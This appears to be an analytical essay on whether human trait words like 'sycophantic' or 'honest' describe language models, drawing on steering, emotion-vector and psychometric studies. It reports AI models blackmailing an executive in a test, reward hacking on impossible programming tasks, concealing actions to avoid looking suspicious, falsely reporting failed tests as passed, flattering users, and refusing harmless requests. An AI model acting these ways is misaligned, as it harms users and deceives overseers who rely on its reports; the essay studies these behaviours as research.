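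The weaker features in Gemma 3 better illustrate how features can run across our trait words. A feature for advocating lethal force made 12.5% of answers misaligned, one for adopting an informal voice or role made 11.7% misaligned, and one for sarcastic asides made 11.3% misaligned. With 240 answers behind each figure, the largest difference is three answers. These features had similar effects even though we would call someone who advocates killing violent and wouldn't think worse of someone for speaking informally. Features can also reduce misalignment in ways our trait words wouldn't suggest. In Gemma 2, adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty to a model trained on harmful medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.3%, though we wouldn't expect politeness to make a person less malicious.

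That does look like cross-cutting, because the features combine manner with morals, which our trait words keep apart. But steering shows only that a feature can change a behaviour. Vetter and colleagues also found that subtracting the features that best produced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it from models trained on harmful answers, so those features were not the main cause of the misalignment. Similarly, an informal voice may be one way to get harmful answers out of Gemma 3 without being part of why any model gives them unprompted.

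### Emotion words as a parallel

Research on emotion words is a useful parallel, because emotion words also belong to folk psychology and researchers have compared many more of them with a model's activations. It can't directly settle anything about trait words, though, because emotions are passing states and traits are lasting tendencies. The largest study, by Sofroniew and colleagues, covers 171 directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they call emotion vectors.

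The 171 emotion vectors differ most along one line, and next most along a second line at right angles to it. Psychologists often describe human emotions by valence, or how pleasant they are, and arousal, or how intense they are. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, position along the first line correlated with valence at 0.81, and position along the second correlated with arousal at 0.66. The vectors also fell into familiar groups, with joy close to excitement and sadness close to grief.

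Several researchers have repeated this part of the study with open models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the original method closely on a version of Gemma 2 27B that Google had trained only to predict text. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used two smaller models. The figures given below from their paper are the best across all layers and two sets of stories.

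| Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The result for valence is solid, but the one for arousal is not. In the two smaller models, the correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.21 when Apertus had written the stories. Hollowell's correlation of 0.67 depended on using all 171 emotions and the later layers. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median fell to 0.43, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated. In *Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma 4 31B, the second line ran from "stubborn" and "vindictive" to "serene" and "nostalgic", which looks more like hostility than intensity.

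The match on valence doesn't show that the model divides emotions as we do. The method yields a vector for any word it is given, so the only real finding is the pattern of similarities between the vectors, which may come largely from how people use the words. Sofroniew and colleagues say they don't find the pattern surprising, and suspect that a much simpler model would show it. Hollowell found support for this in Gemma 2, where the model's fixed vectors for single tokens, before any layer has processed them in context, already had a correlation of 0.48 with valence.

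The emotion vectors differ most clearly from human emotions in how they change over time. A grieving person goes on grieving while she reads a cheerful sentence, but the vectors' activity follows the text from moment to moment. Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a representation of one character's lasting emotional state and did not find one. They rejected a candidate because it also responded to unemotional documents, although it had identified the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases when the character was hiding it and in 39% when the conversation was about something neutral (guessing would give about 7%).

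A language model can look back at earlier text whenever it produces a new token, so it could work out a character's mood each time instead of storing it. Similarly, a model might flatter users in every conversation even though no feature for flattery stays active between replies. On Ryle's account of traits, the lack of such a feature would be no objection to calling the model sycophantic.

### One emotion vector and several kinds of misconduct

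Single emotion vectors changed several kinds of behaviour that people describe with different trait words. In the blackmail test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials without steering. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05, or 5% of the length of a typical activation, the rate rose to 72%. When they added "calm" at the same strength, the rate was 0%.

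The same two vectors affected reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Changing the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 (subtracting it) to 0.1 (adding it) raised the rate of reward hacking from about 5% to about 70%. The same change in the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

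Adding the "calm", "happy" or "loving" feature made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user believed that his paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model politely explained how coincidences can mislead us. With "loving" added, the model told him that he might be painting with extraordinary intuition.

The "calm" vector makes Claude cheat less and flatter more, and no trait word covers that combination. People wouldn't be surprised that one mood affects several traits. A frightened witness, for example, may be less honest, generous and patient than usual. Folk psychology uses both emotion words and trait words for this reason. An emotion vector that affects both cheating and flattery fits this picture, and would be a problem only for someone who expected each trait to have inner causes that it shares with no other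 trait.

Some overlaps may reflect the tone of words rather than character. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) describes a study of Llama and Qwen models in which steering along an arousal direction changed both how often the models refused requests and how sycophantic they were. The study's researchers suggest that the words models use to refuse are mostly unpleasant and low in arousal, so steering changes how likely those words are. On this explanation, refusal changes because of the tone of words such as "sorry" or "cannot", and the change wouldn't show whether a model is principled or timid.

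A few of Claude's results are harder to fit to the emotion words. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the pleasantness of the emotion can't be what matters. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. Adding "desperate" could make the model cheat without any sign of desperation in its written reasoning. Strong anger, however, reduced blackmail because the model acted much as a furious person would, telling the whole company about the executive's affair instead of using it to bargain.

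The steering results have also replicated less well than the pattern of similarities. In *Gemotions*, Gemma 4's blackmail rate was 86% without steering and stayed between 82% and 91% when "calm" or "desperate" was added or subtracted. With 100 trials per setting, differences this small could well be due to chance, and the rate had little room to rise.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, tested a different effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Sofroniew and colleagues had asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities. They found that adding the emotion vectors that were more active on activities Claude preferred made it prefer an activity more (a correlation of 0.85 across 35 emotions). Hong also found vectors that were more active on the activities Llama preferred, but adding them lowered the activities' ratings (a correlation of −0.96), although the changes were tiny. Hong thinks Llama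 reacts to pleasant emotions by rejecting unsafe activities more strongly. So even if "content" is close to the same neighbours in two models, it may have opposite effects on what they choose. A trait word could likewise match a direction in every model and still affect each model's behaviour differently.

### Emotions or situations

Emotion words may only approximate what drives the behaviour. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that models may organise their activations around kinds of situation, such as having few options left or being watched. People describe situations in emotional language, so a direction for running out of options would overlap with "desperate". Researchers who start from stories about 171 emotions will find only that overlap, because their method can't detect anything at right angles to all 171 vectors. In its most general form,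 the cross-cutting argument is that the method would return our own categories even if the model's were quite different.

Peiris relies on Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. In those tests, pleasant emotions made the model more likely to take destructive actions, and unpleasant ones made it stop and think. However, desperation, which is unpleasant, rose before reward hacking. Vectors for "paranoia" and "perfectionist" both made the model more careful, although the first is an emotion and the second is a trait. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. "Desperate" rose as it struggled and fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

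Ordinary psychology can easily explain these results, though Peiris finds them hard to explain if the vectors represent something like emotions. Cheerful people can be careless, and desperate people sometimes cheat. Most of us have felt satisfied with an answer that turned out to be wrong. A paranoid person and a perfectionist would both check twice before deleting a file, and the trait word "cautious" already describes what they have in common.

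The test Peiris proposes is better than these arguments. Anthropic reported two cases in which the model hid what it was doing, for instance by widening a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but Anthropic published no emotion readings for these cases. If the emotion vectors were flat there, emotion words would fail to describe something important. Trait words might still describe it, since "manipulative" and "secretive" are close to the features' existing labels.

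A later experiment comes close to testing the idea directly. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for a task going badly from stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that went well or badly. They had models write the stories without using any emotional words. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests, on which it cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the new direction reduced this to 39%, while subtracting the "desperate" direction at the same strength reduced it to 64%. Subtracting a direction for impossible tasks reduced it to 80%.

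So a direction for a situation worked better than the best-known emotion word. But Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split that direction into two parts, one made up of 53 emotion directions and the other at right angles to all of them. The emotional part accounted for only 34% of the direction's squared length, yet when they subtracted each part at full strength, the emotional part brought cheating down to 33% and the other part brought it down to 70%. The other part is whatever remained after they removed the emotions, so it may include irrelevant material that weakened its effect.

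This partly supports Peiris, because something outside the emotion words does affect cheating. But most of the effect came from a blend that emotion words can describe: desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed, frustrated and the opposite of calm. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that the whole direction is better understood as the model's overall reading of how the work is going than as a single emotion. None of the 171 words on the list fits it alone, but several together come fairly close.

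The results are less clear outside Qwen. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the direction reduced cheating from 19% to 4%, but adding it didn't increase cheating. In Gemma 4 31B, steering worked on one task but had no effect on another, whose instructions didn't make clear whether copying a competitor's file was forbidden. The steering changes were also about ten times as large as the natural rise along the direction before Qwen cheated, so the direction probably explains only part of the cheating that happens without steering.

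Pushing twice as hard in Qwen reduced cheating to 0%, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after seeing that it had failed. Trait words would not have led anyone to expect this side effect. The direction seems to carry both the distress that leads to cheating and the recognition that something has gone wrong, so removing one removes the other. We would hesitate to call the model dishonest, because it appears to misread the result rather than lie about it, but anyone who looked only at the cheating rate would have called it honest.

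## Trait words as descriptions at a coarser level

Goedecke writes in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* that GPT-4o really is more obsequious than o3, even though it is unclear which patterns inside the models the word "obsequious" tracks. We describe people this way too, without knowing anything about their brains. If "obsequious" describes a pattern that many finer features produce together, the word can be true of a model even when no single feature matches it.

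This coarser-level reading is the main reply to elimination, and philosophers developed the ideas behind it decades before anyone looked for features in language models. But someone could defend any word this way, so the reading needs a test that some words would fail.

### Why money isn't a physical category

Gresham's law in economics holds that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, asks what such a law would look like in the vocabulary of physics. Every payment is a physical event, but some involve strings of shell beads, some dollar bills, and some signing a cheque. A physical description covering them all would be a long list joined by "or". It would also have to cover every kind of money people could have used but never did.

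Fodor accepts that everything economists talk about is physical, but he thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if every category in economics matched a category in physics. He expects psychology and neurology to be related in the same way. Suppose psychologists classify mental states by the behaviour they lead to. The brain events behind one kind of mental state then need only have that effect in common, and can otherwise differ as much as beads and cheques, which can both be used as money.

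Economists could get a match by recognising a separate kind of monetary system for each physical form of money, but then they could no longer say what happens in monetary systems in general, which was the point of the category. Fodor prefers to keep the broad category and accept that its laws have exceptions, which a lower-level science can explain. He also sees no reason higher-level categories shouldn't cut across lower-level ones, and thinks the words of ordinary language certainly cut across those of physics. On this view, we should normally expect cross-cutting, so finding it between features and trait words is no evidence against the words.

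However, the argument only protects categories that support a generalization like Gresham's law. Many events move something to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a use for that category. Joining two good categories with "or" doesn't produce a third good one either. Fodor accepts that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis and that friction causes heat, but he denies there is a law that sunlight or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat. "Sycophantic" could be like "money" or like "carbohydrate synthesis or heat". To find out, we have to ask what we can predict or explain about sycophantic models as a group.

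### Patterns that make prediction easier

*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) proposes a test for whether a pattern is real. Its example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, forming five black bars across the picture, but a few dots are the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, while stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. With enough wrong dots, the list of exceptions becomes so long that using the rule saves nothing, and the pattern no longer counts as real.

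A simple rule is often good enough even if it has exceptions. Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the colour of the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts that he will lose some bets. Brown uses a more complicated rule that predicts some of the dots Jones gets wrong. Brown wins a larger share of his bets, but Jones can place more bets with less work and may end up just as rich. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how serious errors are and how much effort we can put in. A user who hears that a model is sycophantic and discounts its praise is like Jones, while a researcher who checks which of several million features are active is more like Brown.

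Different processes can also produce the same pattern. Dennett made some of his pictures by printing clean bars and adding noise. He made others by scattering dots more densely around five centres, then repeatedly picking a small window at random and giving every dot in it the majority colour. Bars gradually appeared, although nothing in the procedure specified a bar. Dennett thinks beliefs are patterns of this second sort, whereas Fodor expects each belief to correspond to a structure in the brain. A trait could similarly be a clear pattern in a model's conduct even if no single part of the model produces it on its own.

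One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of about ten trillion of these cells. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps. Or we could work out a good chess move, and accept that we will be wrong when the program plays badly.

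Dennett uses this trade-off to answer Churchland. A complete description of someone's neurons would predict more of her behaviour than folk psychology does, but it would be so cumbersome that nobody would switch to it. To replace folk psychology, neuroscientists would have to find a pattern that is better overall, which he thinks is possible but unlikely. A replacement is more likely for language models, because the finer description is much easier to use. Researchers can read every number in a model, and a computer can check thousands of features while the model writes.

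### Theories that compete and theories that don't

Churchland argued for eliminating folk psychology because it fits poorly with neuroscience. McCauley (1986), in *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology*, objects that the consequences of a poor fit depend on whether the two theories are at the same level. Theories at the same level replace one another over time as accounts of the same things. Theories at different levels coexist, and the lower one describes the parts of what the higher one describes. He distinguishes four cases.

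| | Good fit between the theories | Poor fit between the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Same level, one after the other | The new theory corrects the old one, as Kepler's corrected Copernicus's | The new theory eliminates the old one, as modern chemistry eliminated phlogiston |
| Different levels, at the same time | Each theory constrains the other, as with thermodynamics and statistical mechanics | Both theories stay and explain different aspects of the same thing, as with psychology and neuroscience |

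McCauley finds no case in the history of science where a theory eliminated another at a different level. Even where theories at two levels fit together best, nobody has suggested that gases, pressures and temperatures aren't real because statistical mechanics explains them. Where the fit is poor, scientists need the higher-level theory even more, because it is the only practical way to handle the regularities it describes. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* similarly argues that classical genetics should not be eliminated just because it fails to reduce to molecular genetics.

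Features are parts of the process that produces a model's behavior, and trait words describe that behavior. If that puts them at different levels, then finding two features behind sycophantic behavior gives us no more reason to drop the word "sycophantic" than biochemistry gives us to stop talking about digestion.

### Two answers for the eliminativist

An eliminativist can reply that trait words have rivals at their own level. McCauley himself expects experimental cognitive psychology, not neuroscience, to replace common-sense psychology eventually. He compares common-sense psychology to Galileo's law of free fall, which still works well for short falls near the ground but survives only as a faint image in modern physics. On this view, the rivals of "sycophantic" would be phrases such as "gives in to false claims" and "flatters", which describe the same conduct more finely. Researchers may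 think of such phrases by looking at features, and many feature labels, such as "sycophantic praise", already describe conduct.

This answer is sound, but it shifts the argument away from the mismatch with features. The eliminativist now has to show that the finer phrases describe conduct better than "sycophantic" does, and adopting a better set of words for conduct would revise the vocabulary.

The other answer is that this defence could protect any word. Churchland's alchemist could say that "ensouled by mercury" was always a description at a coarser level. Dennett's test does exclude some vocabularies, such as astrology. He points out that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers describe. But someone who knows that a substance shines like a metal can bet that it will melt when heated. This saves some effort over listing each substance's properties separately, so the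 alchemist's category counts as a real pattern. If so, describing a real pattern is not enough to justify keeping a word.

A clever enough observer can also find patterns in a system that the system doesn't use. Goedecke, who can't read German well enough to recognise verbs, imagines a mind-reader who can. By combining Goedecke's brain responses to various strings of letters, the mind-reader could find a pattern that occurs whenever Goedecke sees a German verb. But finding it would depend on the mind-reader's knowledge of German, which Goedecke lacks. Goedecke therefore recommends distrusting a pattern unless strengthening or weakening it changes what the model does. This is a good requirement for trait words too, but we first need to know what it means to strengthen a trait that has several parts.

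### Two kinds of cholesterol

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use total cholesterol to show how a coarse variable can mislead. In their example, doctors notice that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease, and recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. But total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, with HDL, which prevents it. The paper's invented figures treat each kind as either low or high, and the total as medium when exactly one is high.

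| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

Setting someone's total cholesterol to medium could therefore mean two different things, and Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. In their imaginary population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. About 61% of those with a medium total have heart disease. A doctor can use this figure to predict the risk of a patient whose cholesterol nobody has altered. But a drug that brings a patient's total to medium will make the risk either 10% or 80%, depending on which kind of cholesterol ends up high.

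A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If the trial drug leaves patients with high HDL and low LDL, doctors will see a risk of 10%, and they couldn't tell from the results that another drug could produce the same total cholesterol and a risk of 80%. Steering a model with a single direction for sycophancy has the same limitation, because it tests only one mixture of whatever the trait contains.

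Spirtes and Scheines then change the figures so that the risk is 10% when both kinds of cholesterol are low, 30% when either one is high, and 80% when both are. A medium total now means a 30% risk however a doctor brings it about. This suggests that a coarse variable is sound for causal use if every fine-grained way of setting it to a given value has the same effect on the outcome. Whether a variable meets this condition depends on the outcome. In the same example, HDL also causes a second disease, whose rate is 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it is high. Total cholesterol is therefore sound for predicting an intervention's effect on the heart, but not on the rate of the second disease.

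The equal effects that this condition requires aren't always a coincidence. An eliminativist might expect coarse variables to fail the condition because, as Spirtes and Scheines note, it holds only for certain values of the probabilities, and a standard assumption in causal inference rules out such coincidences. But a sale is the same whether the buyer pays in banknotes or by cheque, because the seller accepts both for the same goods. Similarly, if a layer in a language model reads an activation only along the direction (1, 1), then (2, 0) and (0, 2) both score 2, and the layer responds to them identically. Evidence that later layers read the parts of a trait in this way would be a good reason to treat the trait as one cause.

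### A worked example with sycophancy

Suppose a model has one feature for agreeing with the user's false claims, active at strength *a*, and another for praising the user, active at strength *p*. We define sycophancy as their sum:

S = a + p

Suppose also that the average number of errors the model endorses in a conversation, E, depends only on the feature for agreement:

E = 0.4a

If the two features are always equally active in ordinary use, *a* is half of S, so

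E = 0.4 × S/2 = 0.2S

Anyone who knows how sycophantic the model is being can then predict the number of errors perfectly, without knowing that sycophancy has two parts. The table shows what happens when a researcher starts from the first row and raises S by 1.

| Situation | a | p | S | Errors predicted from S | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, mild | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
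| Ordinary use, strong | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Researcher raises agreement | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Researcher raises praise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Raising S through agreement adds 0.4 errors, while raising it through praise adds none. No formula can predict this difference from S alone, because S is 3 in both cases. "Sycophantic" is therefore useful here for predicting errors but not for deciding how to intervene.

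Suppose a developer removes all the praise from the model in the "strong" row. S falls from 4 to 2, so the developer can truthfully say that the model is half as sycophantic as before. Users who conclude that it now endorses half as many errors will be wrong, since that number is still 0.8. The intervention has also made the word unreliable for prediction, because the two features no longer rise together and the old rule now predicts only 0.4. The example is realistic, since false agreement hardly changed when Vennemeyer and colleagues steered two Qwen models towards praise.

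The same word can still work for other purposes. If users' satisfaction depends equally on agreement and praise, say as 0.3a + 0.3p, it always equals 0.3S, whichever part a developer changes. Someone studying why people return to a chatbot could then treat sycophancy as a single cause, though someone trying to reduce errors could not. The word also works for any intervention that changes both parts equally.

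Dennett comes close to denying that prediction and intervention can separate like this. In a note, he writes that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the kind he describes has thereby found a causal power, which experimenters can test by varying it. His example is a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch", which draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or typeface does. But this example meets the condition for soundness, since any legible way of writing the message has much the same effect. S doesn't meet that condition, even though it predicts errors just as reliably in ordinary use, so a trait word needs to pass both tests separately.

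### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers have a formal version of this condition, called causal abstraction. They use it to decide when a simple account of a network, such as "this part copies a word from earlier in the text", correctly describes the detailed computation. In the version that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give, L is the detailed model, H is the coarse one, and the requirement is

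τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, a researcher applies an intervention *i* to the detailed model, runs the model, and uses τ to translate the result into coarse terms. On the right, the researcher uses ω to translate the intervention, then runs the coarse model. The two results must agree for every intervention that has a translation. In the sycophancy example, setting *a* to 2 and *p* to 1 gives 0.8 errors on the left. The translated intervention sets S to 3, which gives 0.6 errors on the right. Because these results differ, "sycophancy causes errors at a rate of 0.2" is not a causal abstraction of this model.

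Geiger and colleagues also describe a small network that passes the test. It receives four inputs, each 0 or 1, and part of its task is to check whether the first two are equal. Two hidden units do this. Both are 0 if the inputs are equal, and otherwise one of them is 1, depending on which input is larger. "Unequal" can therefore appear as either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The next layer gives both units the same weights, so it receives the same signal in either case. "Unequal" is therefore a good causal variable in this network, even though it is divided between two units, as a trait word might be divided between several features.

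*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a formal theory in which each variable in a coarse model corresponds to a cluster of detailed variables, and the coarse model can ignore any detailed variables that belong to no cluster. The many features unrelated to character are therefore no objection to trait words.

Researchers can't check the condition completely in a large model. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls it unrealistic to test every input and every setting of the relevant neurons in a deep network. Researchers instead collect evidence from interchange interventions, in which they run a model on one input but set part of it to the value it would have on another. For language models, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes matching each variable in the coarse model to features in the language model, then making the same swap in both. Each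 time the outputs agree, researchers gain more evidence for the coarse model.

This method could easily miss the problem with sycophancy. An interchange intervention uses only values that occur on actual inputs, so if agreement and praise always rise together on the test inputs, every swap will move them together. The rule E = 0.2S would then pass every test but still mispredict what happens when a developer suppresses praise alone. To avoid this, researchers need to use inputs that separate the parts, such as conversations in which the model praises a user who is right, or steer each part by itself.

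Causal abstraction also clarifies the problem with cross-cutting, where trait words share features. In what Geiger and colleagues call a constructive abstraction, each detailed variable can belong to only one coarse variable. If a feature for endorsing false claims belongs to both "sycophantic" and "dishonest", no constructive abstraction can contain both words with all their features. A developer who makes a model less sycophantic may or may not make it more honest, depending on which feature changes. Each word might still be sound by itself for other outcomes. Geiger and colleagues also allow translations in which new variables mix the old ones, as long as no information is lost. Overlap between trait words therefore makes it harder to treat them as separate causes, but doesn't show that they describe nothing.

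### Findings that would count against the coarser-level reading

The coarser-level reading is compatible with a trait having many features, and with those features differing between models, just as money can take many physical forms that differ between countries. The most direct way to challenge the reading is to produce the same overall level of a trait in different ways and compare the results. Researchers could steer one copy of a model towards false agreement and another towards praise, adjusting the strengths until judges rate both equally sycophantic. They could then measure outcomes that people care about, such as how many errors each copy endorses or how often users act on its bad advice. If the outcomes differed a lot, it would be a mistake to treat "sycophantic" as a name for their cause.

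In such a test, strong steering can make a model incoherent, and we would learn little about the trait from a difference caused by incoherence. The effects don't have to be exactly equal, since Fodor is right that higher-level generalisations have exceptions. A developer could reasonably ignore a 2% difference in the number of errors but not a 50% one.

The result also depends on which features researchers use as the fine-grained description. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They recommend judging each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they don't treat lower-level mechanisms as more real than higher-level ones. On this view, a dictionary of features has no automatic priority over trait words, which helps those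 who defend the words. But any pass is provisional, because a word that passes with one dictionary could fail with another that separates the trait into finer parts.

The coarser-level reading would also be weakened if the behaviors that make up a trait did not tend to occur together in ordinary use. If models that flatter were no more likely than others to endorse false claims, users could predict little from knowing that a model is sycophantic. A third threat is a rival description that is about as easy to use and predicts more. In the worked example, the pair "gives in to false claims" and "flatters" would be such a rival, because it uses only one more number and correctly predicts the result of every intervention.

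In that example, though, both replacements are also coarse descriptions of conduct, and each could cover many features. Similarly, the failure of total cholesterol as a guide to treatment gives doctors a reason to measure LDL and HDL separately, but no reason to conclude that cholesterol doesn't exist. To justify eliminating "sycophantic", researchers would have to find that it fails for prediction as well as intervention, and that no way of dividing or narrowing it works better.

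## How well trait words predict what models do

People should be able to predict behavior with a trait word, even if the word is only a coarse description of behavior. Psychologists have disagreed for nearly a century about how well this works for humans, and much of their argument also applies to language models.

### The debate about human consistency

In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. For example, pupils marked their own test papers without knowing that the researchers had already recorded their answers, reported their own results in athletic contests, and handled puzzle boxes containing coins they could pocket. If honesty is one general trait, a child who cheats in the classroom should also be more likely to take the coins. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May reported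 that scores on different kinds of test had an average correlation of only a little over 0.2, on a scale where 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that it predicts the other exactly. Children were more consistent when two tests were very similar. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations.

Walter Mischel extended this to traits in general in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He argued that correlations between a person's behaviour in different situations, or between a questionnaire score and behaviour, rarely exceed about 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in behaviour. Many psychologists read the book as showing that broad traits hardly matter.

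The best-known reply came from Seymour Epstein, who argued in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person, much as a single exam question is a poor measure of a student. If we average over many occasions, the accidents of each one tend to cancel out. A standard formula in psychology gives the size of the effect:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between two single tests, k is the number of tests in each average, and R is the correlation between two such averages. The formula assumes that every pair of tests has the same correlation. The table uses r = 0.23 and also shows how well an average predicts a single new test.

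| Tests averaged | Correlation with another average of as many tests | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

Averages over 25 tests predict each other very well, but an average over any number of tests correlates with one new test at no more than 0.48, the square root of 0.23. Epstein and Mischel were therefore both right, Epstein that "honest" can predict how a child behaves over a school year and Mischel that it is a weak guide to what she will do with the coins on a given afternoon.

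A developer with a million users cares about a model's average behavior, and can measure it easily by giving the model the same test thousands of times. But a user who is about to show the model her business plan cares about how it will behave in that one conversation.

### What models report about themselves

Psychologists usually measure human traits with questionnaires, and many researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models. People's answers fall into groups that roughly match the Big Five. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which models' answers did not fall into these groups. Models also tended to agree with statements regardless of content, which is a problem for any questionnaire.

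Models' scores on personality questionnaires also don't predict much about their behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, then tested their behaviour on tasks adapted from human psychology. In a test of sycophancy, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised the agreeableness it reported, but hardly changed how often it gave in to the user.

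The tasks may explain some of this failure. Han and colleagues measured honesty partly by how well a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, and we don't normally call an overconfident person dishonest. Model size may also matter. The largest Qwen model matched the human direction 82% of the time, but it was the only model that clearly beat chance.

Questionnaires written for people may also cover the wrong things. Contreras tested this by writing 300 new items about habits that language models are known for, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras then ran a factor analysis on 240 of the items, looking for a few underlying scores, called factors, that would account for the correlations between answers. For instance, if models that report adding disclaimers also report writing long introductions,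 one factor can represent both.

The analysis produced five factors: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment), boldness (being original and opinionated), guardedness (refusing ambiguous requests) and verbosity (adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help). Separate halves of the data gave almost the same factors, as did nearly every reanalysis that left out one developer's models. None clearly matched a Big Five trait.

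To compare these self-reports with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to 20 ordinary user prompts. A panel of three language models rated all the answers on the five factors, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
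| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.51 |

A model's self-reports barely predict how people perceive it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while human raters found it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity is a partial exception, but with only 25 models even a correlation of 0.40 could be due to chance, and models that reported being verbose did not write noticeably longer answers. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the resulting ranking of the models was unrelated to the first.

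This counts against questionnaires, but not against trait words. The right-hand column of the table gives trait words some support. People and language models, rating separately, broadly agreed about which models were guarded and which were bold, and the language models rated many answers that no person in the study had seen. "Guarded" therefore describes a difference between models that observers can recognise.

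The difference is hard to see in a single answer, though. Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings by randomly splitting each model's ratings in half and comparing the halves. Guardedness had the highest reliability of the five, at 0.62, with a typical model having 37 ratings. Working backwards from those figures with the averaging formula gives a correlation of about 0.04 between two single ratings of the same model. Some of the noise in single ratings comes from the raters, and most of the 20 prompts were not written to bring out caution. Still, the result fits the pattern Epstein described, in which traits show up in averages but almost vanish in individual cases.

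The results also bear on how researchers score traits. The models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. Many steering experiments rely on a language model to judge whether a trait has increased. If language models share an idea of responsiveness that differs from ours, the judge could report an increase that people would not see. The evidence is only suggestive, since the gap between the two correlations barely reached statistical significance in one test among many.

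### One model in four kinds of task

*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces questionnaires with 3,200 scenarios in which a model has to choose between two ways of acting. The scenarios cover 20 patterns of behaviour that psychologists already measure in people, including organisation, obedience, modesty and five sorts of risk-taking. For organisation, one option is to sort everything into stable categories before starting, and the other is to begin with a loose arrangement and adapt it along the way. Both options are sensible, so a model can't just pick the one that sounds virtuous.

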